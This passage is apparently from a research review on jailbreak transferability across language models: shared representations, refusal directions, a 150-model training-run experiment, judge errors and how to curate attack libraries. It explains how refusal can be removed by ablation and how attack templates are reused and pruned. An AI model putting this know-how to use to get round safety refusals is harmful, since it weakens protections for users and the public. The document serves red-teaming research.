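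Further training of any kind can also change a model's vulnerability. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* trained three open models on refusals written by OpenAI's o1-mini to make them safer, but the success rate of jailbreaks rose on all three, by up to 16.6 percentage points. A listener asked Angell whether Qwen's new resistance came from its teacher or from the extra training itself, and he replied that there wasn't enough evidence to tell. Training the student on the same number of answers from an unrelated model would help to settle this.

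The timing also gives reason for doubt, because similarity jumped early in training and then levelled off, while transfer did not follow the same curve. Angell and colleagues suggest that this is because they measured similarity at one layer, whereas an attack's success depends on the whole model. Their abstract for *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* describes distillation as "causally" increasing transfer in the conference listing, but "systematically" in the proceedings. The second is a weaker claim and fits the evidence better.

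### The same behaviour with different representations

*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) offers a rival account, in which models trained on similar data for similar purposes learn to give similar outputs for the same inputs, even if their representations differ. Text attacks should then transfer between the models, but attacks that change the representations directly should not.

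They prove this for a simple network whose output is *f*(*x*) = *w* · *φ*(*x*), where *φ*(*x*) is the representation of the input and *w* is a list of weights. A second network rotates the representation and rotates the weights to compensate, so it gives the same output for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks. But if an attacker adds a change *δ* to the representation itself, the output changes by *w* · *δ* in the first network and by *w* · *Qδ* in the second, where *Q* is the rotation. If *Q* is random and the attacker has chosen the best *δ* for the first network, the share of the effect that carries over is zero on average, with a standard deviation of 1/√*H* for representations of length *H*. Llama 3 8B has an *H* of 4,096, which would make the standard deviation about 1.6%.

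"Similar representations" means different things in the two accounts. Angell and colleagues' measure compares prompts' nearest neighbours, which a rotation leaves unchanged, so these two networks would have a perfect similarity of 1. But Gupta and colleagues' argument about text also holds when *Q* stretches the representation unevenly, which can change the neighbours. Two models with low similarity could therefore still fail on exactly the same prompts. This may be another reason some dissimilar pairs in Angell and colleagues' study showed strong transfer.

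Gupta and colleagues sought to explain why two teams had found in 2024 that images designed to jailbreak one vision-language model, which accepts both pictures and text, did not work on others. Each such model uses its own component to convert images into representations, so an image acts more like a direct change to the representation than like text. To test this, Gupta and colleagues developed text attacks on pairs of vision-language models and tried them on 14 others. The success rate for a single attack ranged from 0 to 100%, and the attacks seemed to work better on models built on the same language model. Image attacks transferred only between models whose representations were closely aligned.

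The researchers also tested standalone language models, using attacks that insert learned numbers instead of words. These attacks jailbroke the model they were developed on but had almost no effect on other models with representations of the same length. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, calls geometric alignment the deciding mechanism for attacks of this kind.

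Attack libraries store text, or instructions for producing it, so on this account their entries can transfer even if the models' representations do not closely match. But similar behaviour does not fully explain transfer, because it leaves open why the models behave alike when attacked. The likely reasons are common training data and similar safety training, which lead back to the explanations of Wei and colleagues.

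Text attacks don't always transfer either. In 2024, Meade and colleagues studied attacks that add a string of characters, found by automated search, to a request. Angell and colleagues cite that work as evidence that transfer is inconsistent, especially to models with heavy safety training. In Angell and colleagues' own tests, such strings also transferred less well than the research that introduced them had suggested.

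### Whether refusal works the same way in different models

Similarity on harmless text is at best indirect evidence about safeguards, so a more direct approach is to compare how models represent refusal. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in several open models depended on a single direction in each model's representations. Removing that direction made a model comply with harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

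An attack that weakens the refusal direction, the internal signal associated with refusing a request, could break several models for the same reason. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (2025) found evidence of this for strings added to the end of a request. Transfer was more likely when the plain request activated the refusal direction only weakly and when the string pushed the representation further away from it. Shifts in unrelated directions also mattered, but similarity in meaning between requests was only weakly related to transfer. This explanation is more specific than general similarity because it identifies a signal that researchers can measure and change.

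Later work suggests that refusal involves more than a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 categories of refusal, including refusals for safety reasons and refusals because the model lacks an ability. Each category had its own direction, though the directions for safety-related categories were closer to one another than to the rest. Strengthening any of these directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful and harmless requests. The paper explains this by a core that all the categories share, along with features specific to each.

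*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma. In all three, a classifier trained to recognise safety refusals was better at recognising refusals due to missing knowledge than the other way round. The base models already showed this pattern, so it seems to come from pretraining rather than later refusal training. But the components most closely associated with refusal were concentrated in the last fifth of the layers in Llama and Qwen, and spread between 12% and 60% of the way through the layers in Gemma. The three families may therefore compute a similar signal in different ways, and an attack that interferes with the computation in one family need not do so in another.

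Refusal can work differently across languages even within one model. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) found that the refusal direction for Belarusian was nearly parallel to the one for English, but those for Bashkir, Tajik and Yoruba diverged substantially. At the layer used for English, the Bashkir direction was almost unrelated to the English one, and the Bashkir refusal signal was strongest several layers later. An earlier study had found nearly parallel directions in every language it tested. The new result is consistent with mismatched generalization, since safety training in English may not carry over to a language that the model represents differently.

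Different attacks may also exploit the same mechanism within a model. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) measured how several types of jailbreak shift a model's representation of a harmful request. The shifts were similar even for attacks with very different wording, and reversing the shift from one type could reduce the success of others. Ball and colleagues conclude that these types share an underlying mechanism. Angell, who is more doubtful, thinks that attacks with added strings largely suppress the refusal direction, whereas persona attacks involve something more general. He suspects that nobody has found the cause of jailbreaks because there are several causes. If he is right, two models could share the weaknesses behind some attacks in a library but not others.

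## How much depends on a single training run

Llama, Qwen and Gemma differ in their data, architecture and safety training, so comparing them can't show which difference makes an attack work on one and fail on another. In October 2026, Chang and colleagues asked whether training the same model twice would produce two models vulnerable to the same jailbreaks. If not, an attack found on one model and added to a library may reflect an accident of that model's training.

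### 150 closely related models

The experiment builds on *DataDecide* (2025), a collection of small models trained on 25 data recipes. A data recipe is a body of text and the rules for filtering it, removing duplicates and mixing in other sources. For each recipe, the collection includes three pretraining runs of a model with one billion parameters. The runs differ only in their seed, a number that determines the random starting weights and the order of the text. Chang and colleagues gave two copies of each of the 75 base models the same safety training, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models.

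They then sent every model 3,212 prompts, each wrapping a harmful request in a jailbreak, and collected 20 responses to each prompt. A prompt's non-refusal rate is the share of its responses that the judge did not classify as a refusal. Each model has a list of 3,212 rates, and the correlation between two models' lists measures whether the same prompts tend to break both. A model can be easier to attack overall without lowering the correlation.

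Twenty responses give only a rough estimate of each rate. If a model refuses a prompt half the time, it might refuse 8 times in one batch of 20 and 12 times in the next, so even two batches from one model would not match perfectly. To correct for this, Chang and colleagues compared each model's odd-numbered responses with its even-numbered ones and estimated how well two full batches of 20 would agree. They then used this self-agreement, *ρ*, to correct the correlation between models:

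corrected correlation = measured correlation / √(*ρ*₁*ρ*₂)

For models that share a base model, the measured correlation was about 0.93 and the self-agreement about 0.945, so the corrected correlation is 0.984. The correction also passed a direct check, in which the team repeated the safety training of twelve models with the same examples in the same order, changing only how the work was divided among chips. The measured correlation between the original and the repeat was 0.945, and the corrected one was 0.9999.

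| What two models share | Average corrected correlation | Range across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Same pretraining run | 0.984 | 0.966–0.994 |
| Same data, separate pretraining runs | 0.811 | 0.716–0.857 |
| Neither the run nor the data recipe | 0.779 | 0.456–0.863 |

A separate pretraining run lowers the correlation by 0.173, and changing the data as well lowers it by only another 0.032. The three averages were in the same order for all 25 recipes. Before the experiment, Chang and colleagues predicted that the data would matter at least as much as the run.

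The data may matter more than this comparison suggests. The 25 recipes come from only five groups of source collections, and many are variants or mixtures of one another, so models with "different data" often learned from some of the same text. Models from one recipe, which keeps only the 3% of documents that a classifier rated highest, differed more from the rest. Their average correlation with models from other recipes was 0.647, although separate runs of that recipe correlated at 0.794, close to the usual figure. Data also affects how often a model breaks, not just which prompts break it. The choice of recipe explained an estimated 49% of the differences in models' average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run, though the uncertainty is large.

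The seed itself mattered little. Chang and colleagues retrained one base model twice from its original seed, so the starting weights and the order of the text were identical. Models from these three runs correlated at 0.844, only slightly above the 0.814 for runs of that recipe with different seeds. The copies' weights already differed after the first training step, probably because chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which changes the rounding. Two runs with the same starting weights, which Zhu and colleagues would not call independent, can therefore differ in their vulnerability to jailbreaks almost as much as two runs with different seeds.

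### What carries over to another model

Of the 3,212 prompts, 1,212 combine one of 300 harmful requests with one of 91 attack templates. The template that worked best on one model was also the best on the other in 67% of same-run pairs, but in only 27% of pairs from separate runs on the same data. The 27% figure is far above the 1% expected if the best template were random, but a tester who tried only the top template from one model on a new model would usually miss that model's best one.

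Part of this instability comes from measurement. Each template appears in only 5 to 24 prompts, and the best template differs a third of the time even between models from the same run. But larger leads also reverse more often between separate runs than within one. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed in 2.2% of comparisons within the same run and 25.3% between separate runs. For leads of more than 20 points, the figures were 0.05% and 8.9%.

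Wen and colleagues found that the best skill varied between targets. Some of that variation could come from the particular training runs rather than the developers' data or safety methods. When a library ranks its entries by past success, as AutoDAN-Turbo does, the ranking should therefore be treated as provisional on a new target.

Chang and colleagues also tested how often prompts that are reliable on one model are also reliable on another (the carry-over rate). They call a prompt reliable on a model if its non-refusal rate is at least 90%. For same-run pairs, the carry-over rate was 75.0%, and on average 16.2% of prompts were reliable on both models. The carry-over rate should be compared with the base rate, the share of all prompts that are reliable on a typical model, which is about 21.6% (0.162 / 0.750).

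| Pair | Carry-over rate | Compared with the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Same run | 75.0% | 3.5 times |
| Same data, separate runs | 60.9% | 2.8 times |
| Different data | 58.7% | 2.7 times |

If a library contained 100 prompts that were reliable on one of these models, about 59 would also be reliable on a model trained on different data, compared with about 22 of 100 prompts chosen at random from the test set.

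Even an identical model would not reach 100%, because a prompt near the threshold can pass or fail by chance. A prompt with a true non-refusal rate of exactly 90% gets at least 18 non-refusals out of 20 only about 68% of the time. The 75.0% for models from the same run is therefore a more realistic ceiling. If a library's full advantage is the gap between the base rate and that ceiling, it keeps about 70% of that advantage when the target has different training data.

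Prompts that stop being reliable usually lose only part of their strength. On average, only 0.2% of prompts had a success rate of at least 90% on one model and at most 10% on a model from a separate run with the same data, rising to 0.4% when the data differed. The best 10% of prompts on one model kept about 93% of their average strength on a separate run with the same data and 92% on a model with different data. A tester who can make several attempts per request would probably lose little by reusing these prompts.

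### Common and run-specific vulnerability

The results can support the view that models share most of their weaknesses or the view that each run has its own. One way to compare the two is to divide up the variation in non-refusal rates between prompts on a single model:

| Source of the variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Common to runs on the same data | 75.9% |
| Particular to the pretraining run | 16.2% |
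| Chance, from having only 20 responses | 6.4% |
| Order of the safety-training examples | 1.5% |

Without the chance component, the common part is 81%, which restates the correlation of 0.811. Even with different data, the correlation is 0.779, so a library built on one of these models gives a good first estimate of what will work on another. This fits Angell and colleagues' finding that attacks often rank alike on models with similar representations.

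However, much of what is shared may reflect strong templates and easy requests. Earlier evidence also suggested that the same requests tend to be easier to jailbreak across models. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) ranked requests by how many attempts each took to succeed, and the rankings for different models typically correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. Individual jailbreaks, by contrast, were not very reliable.

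To remove these general effects, Chang and colleagues estimated the strength of each template and the difficulty of each request, separately for every model. They then subtracted both from the non-refusal rates. Suppose a model has these rates for two templates and two requests:

| | Request 1 | Request 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Template X** | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| **Template Y** | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
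| **Average** | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

Template X is 0.2 above the overall average of 0.5, and request 1 is 0.1 above it, so one would expect their combination to have a rate of 0.8. The actual rate is 0.9. The remaining 0.1 is specific to that combination. Comparing only these remainders across all 1,212 prompts gives a different picture:

| Pair | Original rates | After removing template and request effects |
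|---|---|---|
| Same run | 0.982 | 0.946 |
| Same data, separate runs | 0.772 | 0.421 |
| Different data | 0.741 | 0.365 |
| **Same run minus separate runs** | **0.210** | **0.525** |

The combinations of request and template that work unusually well are still almost the same for models from the same run, but much less similar for models from separate runs. Which templates work unusually well with which requests therefore depends largely on the individual run, though not entirely, since a correlation of 0.365 remains even with different data.

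This method doesn't perfectly separate shared from run-specific vulnerability. Because it estimates each template's strength separately for each model, it also removes differences between runs in template rankings. Those differences are substantial, since the corrected correlation between rankings was 0.741 for separate runs on the same data and 0.980 for models from the same run.

Few prompts work on every model or on none. Chang and colleagues examined twelve models from their main data recipe: three base models, each safety-trained four times. Of the 3,212 prompts, 4.7% were reliable on all twelve models, and 6.7% never had a success rate above 10% on any of them. Across all 150 models, each share was 0.4%, or about a dozen prompts. Including more models can only lower these shares, so they don't measure how much any two models have in common. They show that a prompt that is reliable on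 a few models may not be reliable on others trained in much the same way.

Weaknesses shared across training runs matter more than run-specific ones when choosing which attacks to try first. But run-specific weaknesses are at least as important when assessing the argument that transfer reveals a shared weakness. If a prompt breaks one model, a tester can't infer that the training data made this inevitable, because a model from another run on the same data may resist it.

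The run-specific part can instead indicate that two models share a base model. Comparing non-refusal rates correctly paired a model with the other model from its pretraining run in all 75 cases, and in 98% of cases with only 50 random prompts. Identifying a model's data recipe was harder when its run was not used as a reference, with 24 correct matches out of 50. So if two supposedly unrelated models fail on nearly the same prompts, they more likely share a base model than just training data, at least when their safety training is similar.

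### Refusal inside separate runs

Models from separate runs may refuse in a similar way but differ in which prompts trigger refusal. Chang and colleagues tested this by removing refusal directions from the main recipe's twelve models. Removing another run's direction, unchanged, had almost no effect. But when they first rotated it to align the two models' representations, removing it increased compliance with plain harmful requests by, on average, 90% as much as removing the model's own direction did.

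This suggests that the mechanisms are similar after accounting for differences in how the models arrange their representations. However, the alignment seems to have relied partly on formatting markers common to every prompt, so it doesn't establish that the two directions have the same role.

In a second, more direct test of what differs between runs, Chang and colleagues adjusted the strength of one model's refusal signal on each prompt to match its relative strength in a model from a separate run. In the first three pairs, this raised the correlation from 0.80–0.84 to 0.89–0.90. Across twelve such edits, it closed about half the gap between the separate-run and same-run correlations. Assigning the same values to the wrong prompts made the models less alike, so a change in the signal's overall spread can't explain the result. How strongly each prompt activates refusal therefore seems to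 cause a good part of the difference between runs, at least in these small models.

### The effect of different safety data

All 150 models learned to refuse from the same examples, which developers of competing models would rarely use in full. Chang and colleagues therefore replaced the safety data for some models with an equal number of examples from other public datasets. The table gives the results for the main recipe, separately for prompts from WildJailbreak and for jailbreaks from HarmBench:

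| Pretraining | Safety data | All prompts | WildJailbreak | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same run | same | 0.985 | 0.987 | 0.983 |
| Separate runs | same | 0.814 | 0.854 | 0.773 |
| Same run | different | 0.558 | 0.390 | 0.821 |
| Separate runs | different | 0.470 | 0.339 | 0.684 |

Changing the safety data lowered the correlation more than changing the pretraining run did, so much of the apparent shared vulnerability must have come from shared safety data. The drop was largest on WildJailbreak, probably because the original safety data included training examples from that dataset. On the HarmBench jailbreaks, separate runs with different safety data still correlated at 0.684, so shared safety data can't explain a considerable part of the agreement.

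When both models had the replacement safety data, pairs from the same pretraining run still correlated more strongly (0.966) than pairs from separate runs (0.788). But a run became much harder to recognise after its safety data had changed. The non-refusal rates still identified the correct run for all twelve models tested when nearly all the prompts were used, though often by a small margin, but did so only 14% of the time with 50 prompts.

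A comparison with an outside model also suggests that the correlation between different developers' models would be lower than 0.779. The 150 models had an average correlation of 0.636 with the released version of OLMo 2 1B, even though its safety training followed nearly the same recipe. Even for models trained on the main data recipe, which makes up most of OLMo 2 1B's pretraining data, the average was 0.671.

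A shared pretraining run does not guarantee that models stay alike either. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) examines branches of one run that received different text in the final 500 million tokens. Chang and colleagues report that these branches refused alike after the first stage of post-training but differently after the same further training. A developer who continues pretraining a base model before releasing a new version could therefore change which attacks in a library work on it.

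### Errors by the judge

The judge, a classifier called WildGuard, often misclassified refusals as compliance. Two members of the team labelled 400 responses from the 150 models without seeing the judge's labels. They confirmed only about half of the responses the judge had counted as non-refusals, and found almost no non-refusals that it had missed. The audit therefore lowered the average non-refusal rate from 0.528 to 0.278.

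Such errors are common. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared judges with human labels on 596 responses. A specialised classifier marked too many responses as successful attacks, while three general language models missed between 35% and 94% of real successes. Gao recommends correcting success rates for the share of positive verdicts that humans confirm, as Chang and colleagues did. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that leading judges did no better than chance on average under conditions typical of adversarial tests. WildGuard did better in the audit, agreeing with human labels about 80% of the time.

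A wrong average doesn't by itself change a correlation, but repeated errors can. Models from the same run often write nearly identical responses, so the judge may make the same mistake on both. To check this, the team labelled another 1,200 responses, three from each of four models to 100 prompts. These correlations are lower than the main results partly because they have no correction for noise:

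| Labels | Same run | Separate runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.635 | 0.479 | 0.156 |
| WildGuard | 0.773 | 0.570 | 0.203 |

The human labels confirm that models from the same run agree more, though with only four models the difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.036 to 0.294. WildGuard's correlations were higher for both kinds of pair, possibly because its repeated errors make all models look more alike. With either set of labels, the separate-run correlation was about three quarters of the same-run correlation. Qwen3Guard, another automated judge, gave the same ordering across all 150 models, with correlations of 0.987, 0.842 and 0.815.

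The carry-over rates are less certain because they depend on a fixed threshold and the team didn't correct them for judge errors. A prompt that consistently produces a type of refusal that WildGuard misses counts as reliable, although it would be useless to an attacker. The number of reliable prompts is therefore probably too high, and the true carry-over rates could be higher or lower.

### Whether larger models would differ less

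All the models were small and used a Llama-style architecture. Chang and colleagues expected the gap between same-run and separate-run pairs to shrink as models grew, but it was 0.204 with 150 million parameters, 0.211 with 300 million and 0.171 with one billion. There is no clear trend, and the smallest models are hard to compare with the others because, according to the judge, they failed to refuse 78% of the time.

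Some evidence suggests that separate runs of larger models are more alike. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how much models trained with different seeds disagreed when predicting text. After diverging early in training, larger models became more alike again, while smaller ones never did. *PolyPythias* (2025) reports that training was highly consistent across 50 runs of models with up to 410 million parameters, apart from some outliers. But neither study included models trained to refuse, and similar predictions on ordinary text need not lead to similar refusals.

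Repeating the jailbreak experiment on large models would take a lot of computing time because it requires several complete pretraining runs on the same data. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that trained ten models with seven billion parameters, changing only the starting weights. Each run took about 15,000 hours on an A100 chip.

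## Coverage, redundancy and the cost of a growing library

The attack templates that work best on one model are often not the best on another, even when both models learned from the same data. A tester who plans to attack several models therefore has reason to keep many templates, including some that rarely succeed. But each extra template gives the system more to search, and the system may choose it over a better one. In the 1980s and 1990s, AI researchers studied when stored knowledge hurts a system more than it helps, and what a system can delete while still solving every problem it could solve before.

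### The utility problem

Steven Minton noticed the utility problem in PRODIGY, a program that solved tasks such as stacking blocks and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY searched through possible sequences of actions and learned control rules for which actions to try or avoid. Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring effective search control rules*, pointed out that such rules help only if applying them saves more time in total than is spent checking whether they apply. PRODIGY had to check its rules at every step of a search, so it could become slower as it learned.

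Minton's measure of a rule's value compares the two sides directly:

utility = application frequency × average saving − matching cost

The application frequency of an entry in an attack library is the share of attempts in which the attacker model uses it, and its average saving is the average number of queries it saves per use. Its matching overhead is what it adds to every attempt, even when unused. Suppose the attacker model uses an entry in 2% of attempts, the entry saves three queries each time, and its matching overhead is equivalent to 0.05 queries. Its utility is 0.02 × 3 − 0.05 = +0.01 queries per attempt. If its frequency halves, its utility falls to 0.01 × 3 − 0.05 = −0.02, and the system would do better without it.

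The entry's utility can turn negative even if the entry itself doesn't get worse. If the library gains a second entry that does the same job, each may come up half as often, and both will then have negative utility. Deleting one would restore the other's utility to +0.01, but deleting both at once would lose an entry worth keeping.

PRODIGY discarded rules with negative utility. According to Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's account of the system, it typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules it solved problems two to three times faster, nearly as fast as with rules written by hand. Zito-Wolf also noted that the utility measure could credit poor rules with savings that came from good ones, which made the good ones look less useful than they were. An attack library has the same problem when the attacker model receives several entries at once and the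 system doesn't record which one the model used.

Francis and Ram (1994), in *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, compared programs like PRODIGY with case-based ones. They concentrated on swamping, the form of the utility problem in which a library grows so large that searching it costs more than its contents save. Suppose a problem takes *C* steps without learned knowledge and *C*′ steps with it, and each step costs *R*. Learning pays off as long as the extra cost of each retrieval stays below a limit:

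limit for control rules = *R*(*C* − *C*′) / *C*′

limit for cases = *R*(*C* − *C*′)

Suppose learning cuts a search from 1,000 steps to 100, and each step takes one unit of time. A program with control rules consults them at each of the 100 steps, so each retrieval can add up to 9 units before the time saved is used up. A case-based program retrieves a case once and then adapts it, so that retrieval can add up to 900 units. ASTRA and AutoDAN-Turbo fall between the two because they search their libraries for each attempt, and a request may take many attempts.

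Faster hardware helps but doesn't remove the problem, as Francis and Ram argued in *The Utility Problem in Case-Based Reasoning* (1993). A computer may compare a new problem with all stored cases at once, but it still has to pick the best match, and that takes longer as the number of cases grows. Their possible remedies were to delete cases, search only part of the library or learn less.

### What each case contributes

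PRODIGY could discard rules safely because it could still solve problems without them, only more slowly. A pure case-based system can solve problems only by using its cases, so deleting the wrong one can make some problems permanently unsolvable. To prevent this, Smyth and Keane worked out in *Remembering To Forget* (1995) what each case contributes to the system's competence, the range of problems it can solve.

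The coverage of a case is the set of problems it can solve, and the reachability of a problem is the set of cases that can solve it. Since nobody can list every future problem, Smyth and Keane use the stored cases as a sample. For a case *c* in a case base *C*:

Coverage(*c*) = {*c*′ ∈ *C* : adapting *c* solves *c*′}

Reachable(*c*) = {*c*′ ∈ *C* : adapting *c*′ solves *c*}

From these sets they derive four categories:

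- A pivotal case solves a problem that no other case can solve, so deleting it always reduces competence.
- A spanning case connects areas that other cases cover separately. It becomes necessary only if the system loses one of those cases.
- Support cases form groups in which every member has the same coverage. The system can delete all but one of a group without losing competence.
- An auxiliary case solves only some of the problems that another case solves. Deleting it can slow the system down but never reduces competence.

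A tester can apply the same categories to an attack library by recording which entries work on which requests. Suppose a tester tries five entries on five harmful requests, A to E, first on one model and then on another:

| Entry | Works on first model for | Category | Works on second model for | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B | pivotal | A, B | pivotal |
| 2 | B, C | spanning | B, C | pivotal |
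| 3 | C, D, E | support | none | no coverage |
| 4 | C, D, E | support | E | pivotal |
| 5 | D | auxiliary | D | pivotal |

Entries 1 and 3 together cover all five requests on the first model. If the tester deleted the other three entries as redundant, the library would cover only two requests on the second model instead of all five. Entry 5 looked the least useful on the first model, but it is the only entry that works for request D on the second. Entries 3 and 4 were interchangeable on the first model, but keeping entry 4 instead of entry 3 would have kept request E covered on the second.

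Whether an entry is redundant therefore depends on the target. If the tester counts each combination of request and model as a separate problem, entries 1, 2, 4 and 5 are all pivotal and only entry 3 is auxiliary. In Wen and colleagues' tests, one skill worked on GPT-5.4 but never on GLM 5.2, so a tester who pruned the library using only GLM 5.2 would have deleted it.

The table treats every entry as either working or failing, but real attacks often succeed only some of the time. If two entries each succeed on 30% of attempts at the same request, and the attempts are independent, trying both gives a 51% chance of at least one success. Trying either entry twice gives the same chance. The second entry adds coverage only if it does better on requests or models where the first does poorly.

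Measuring coverage properly also takes many queries. Trying each of 50 entries on all 400 HarmBench requests, with ten responses per pair, would take 200,000 queries for every target, more than three times as many as AutoDAN-Turbo used to build its library. A tester could estimate coverage from past attempts instead, but those records are incomplete because the system tries only the entries it retrieves. An entry that the search rarely returns may seem to cover little because the system has rarely tried it.

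### Deletion and lost competence

Smyth and Keane used their categories to design a policy called footprint deletion. When the case base is full, the system deletes auxiliary cases first, then support cases from the largest group, then spanning cases, and pivotal cases only when no others remain. A second version uses Minton's utility measure to choose among cases in the same category.

They compared the two footprint policies with random deletion and with deletion by utility alone, in a program that estimated home values. The program began with 50 cases, which were enough to solve all 160 test problems, and stored new cases as it worked through the problems. Once it had 75 cases, it had to delete one each time it added one. Competence stayed at 100% under both footprint policies but fell to 86% under random deletion and 80% under utility deletion.

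Since the original 50 cases could solve every problem, the losses came entirely from deletion. A program that had learned nothing would have done better than one that learned new cases and deleted old ones by utility. Utility deletion probably did worse than random deletion because pivotal cases tend to be outliers. The program rarely uses them, so their utility is low, but nothing else can replace them. An attack that works only on one unusually resistant model could look just as dispensable in a library's records.

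In a second experiment, Smyth and Keane varied the limit from 5 to 95 cases. Of the original 50 cases, 20 were pivotal, 25 were support cases in seven groups, and five were auxiliary. The smallest case base that could solve everything therefore needed the 20 pivotal cases and one from each support group, or 27 in total. With a limit just above 25, the footprint policies reached about 90% of full competence and the other two policies about 60%.

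The experiments are small and cover only one kind of problem. They also rely on the assumption that stored cases resemble future problems, and Smyth and Keane warn that their policies work less well where it doesn't hold. That assumption is doubtful for many attack libraries. Wen and colleagues' system, for example, writes new entries only for requests that its earlier attempts failed on, so those entries are not a fair sample of the requests it will receive. The next target may also resist different attacks from the last one.

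Leake and Wilson (2000) argued in *Remembering Why to Remember* that a case base should be judged by how quickly the system solves problems, how many it can solve and how good the solutions are, and that keeping the case base small is only a means to those ends. They tested this with a program that planned routes within and between three cities, comparing ways to shrink a case base of 1,000 routes. A method that favoured coverage left 204 cases, and one that favoured cases that were easy to adapt left 284. Adapting a case took about 10% less effort on average with the larger set, though some of that advantage may come from having more cases to choose from.

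In another of their experiments, 95% of the requests came from the busiest areas. One method selected cases by how much adaptation they would save, weighted by how often each kind of request came up. With case bases of equal size, it beat selecting cases by coverage in all but one test. A tester who mostly studies cyberattacks could likewise justify keeping several overlapping entries for those attacks and fewer for other kinds of harm.

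### How the costs change with language models

Leake and Wilson also suggested that a system able to solve any problem from scratch could decide what to delete based on efficiency alone. An attacker model partly fits this description, since it can invent an attack without a library. ASTRA still succeeded on almost half of its requests after Liu, Zhu and colleagues removed its library. Losing a pivotal entry therefore often makes a request harder but not impossible, so attack libraries are closer to PRODIGY than to the program that valued homes. But ASTRA did much worse without its library on the most resistant target, so competence still matters there.

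Searching has changed too. A computer can now compare a request's embedding with thousands of others in far less time than a language model needs to write one response. For a library of ordinary size, most of the matching cost now comes from irrelevant search results, which take up space in the attacker model's prompt and may mislead the model. In the earlier calculation, a matching cost of 0.05 queries could mean that the system wrongly retrieves the entry in 5% of attempts and wastes one query each time.

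Near-duplicates can also crowd out other strategies when the attacker model receives only a few entries. ASTRA gives its attacker model at most three effective entries at a time. If the three most similar entries are variants of the same strategy, the model receives only one idea, and a different strategy ranked fourth goes unused.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Memento*, measured the effect of retrieving more cases. Memento is an agent that researches questions on the web and recalls plans from earlier tasks, both successful and failed. The table gives its average F1 score, which measures how closely an answer matches the correct one, on seven sets of questions:

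| Cases retrieved | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Average F1** | 59.9 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 64.5 | 64.1 | 63.9 | 63.9 |

Memento gained at most 4.6 points, 3.7 of them from the first case. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a small, high-quality memory works best. The decline after four cases is too slight to show that extra cases do harm, but they evidently stopped helping, and each one lengthens the prompt.

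That experiment varied how many cases Memento retrieved, not how many it stored. In another, Zhou and colleagues let the memory grow over five rounds of learning. When Memento retrieved cases by similarity, it scored 1.2 points higher than the version without cases in the first round, but only 0.4 higher in the fifth. When it learned from past results which cases to retrieve, its advantage fell from 1.8 points to 1.0. The version without cases also improved over the rounds, so the memory had less left to improve. Learned selection outscored retrieval by similarity by 0.6 to 1.0 points in every round.

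### Errors copied from memory

Retrieving the wrong entry wastes a few queries, but storing a bad one can affect many later attempts. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this in three agents, most of the time with GPT-4o mini as the underlying model. One agent wrote code to answer questions about health records, one planned the path of a car, and one identified attacks on networks of connected devices. Each began with between 100 and 180 stored examples and then worked through more than a thousand tasks under four different rules for storing the results:

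| What the agent added to its memory | Health records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every result | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Results that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Results that agreed with the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Storing everything was worse than storing nothing new, though the difference was negligible for network attacks. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a tendency they call experience-following. The more closely a new task resembles a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembles the stored output. If the stored output is wrong, the agent is likely to repeat the mistake. If it then stores its own result, the mistake can spread to later tasks.

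To test this explanation, the researchers gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced its stored outputs with correct ones. The corrected version did better from the start. When the agent stored everything, or everything that a language model approved, the corrected version's lead grew over time. Under the strict rule, the uncorrected version gradually caught up.

In an attack library, experience-following would help an attacker model reproduce strategies that worked, but it would also help false successes spread. Once the library contains a failed attack that a judge marked as successful, the attacker model may later write a very similar one, and the same judge may repeat the mistake, giving the entry a second apparent success.

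Copying can also enlarge a collection of attacks without revealing new weaknesses. *PIPETTE* (2026), which describes a system for testing agents against prompt injection, points out that reusing familiar strategies on new tasks can raise the number of successful attacks, but a developer who trains on them learns nothing about other ways to mislead the agent. Measures of diversity that compare wording may miss this repetition because the same strategy can appear in very different words. *PIPETTE* therefore breaks attacks down into the separate strategies they use.

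Xiong and colleagues also found records that were correct enough to store but poor as examples. The tasks looked similar, but the agent's output was very different from the stored one, so the record gave it hardly any guidance. They call this misaligned experience replay. Libraries that index their entries by request, as ASTRA does, could have the same problem.

One remedy was to delete a record once the agent had retrieved it several times with poor average results. When results were judged against known answers, this raised accuracy from 38.9% to 42.7% on health records and from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks. When a language model judged the results, the same rule lowered accuracy on network attacks from 60.7% to 53.1%, apparently because the model's judgments led to useful records being deleted along with poor ones.

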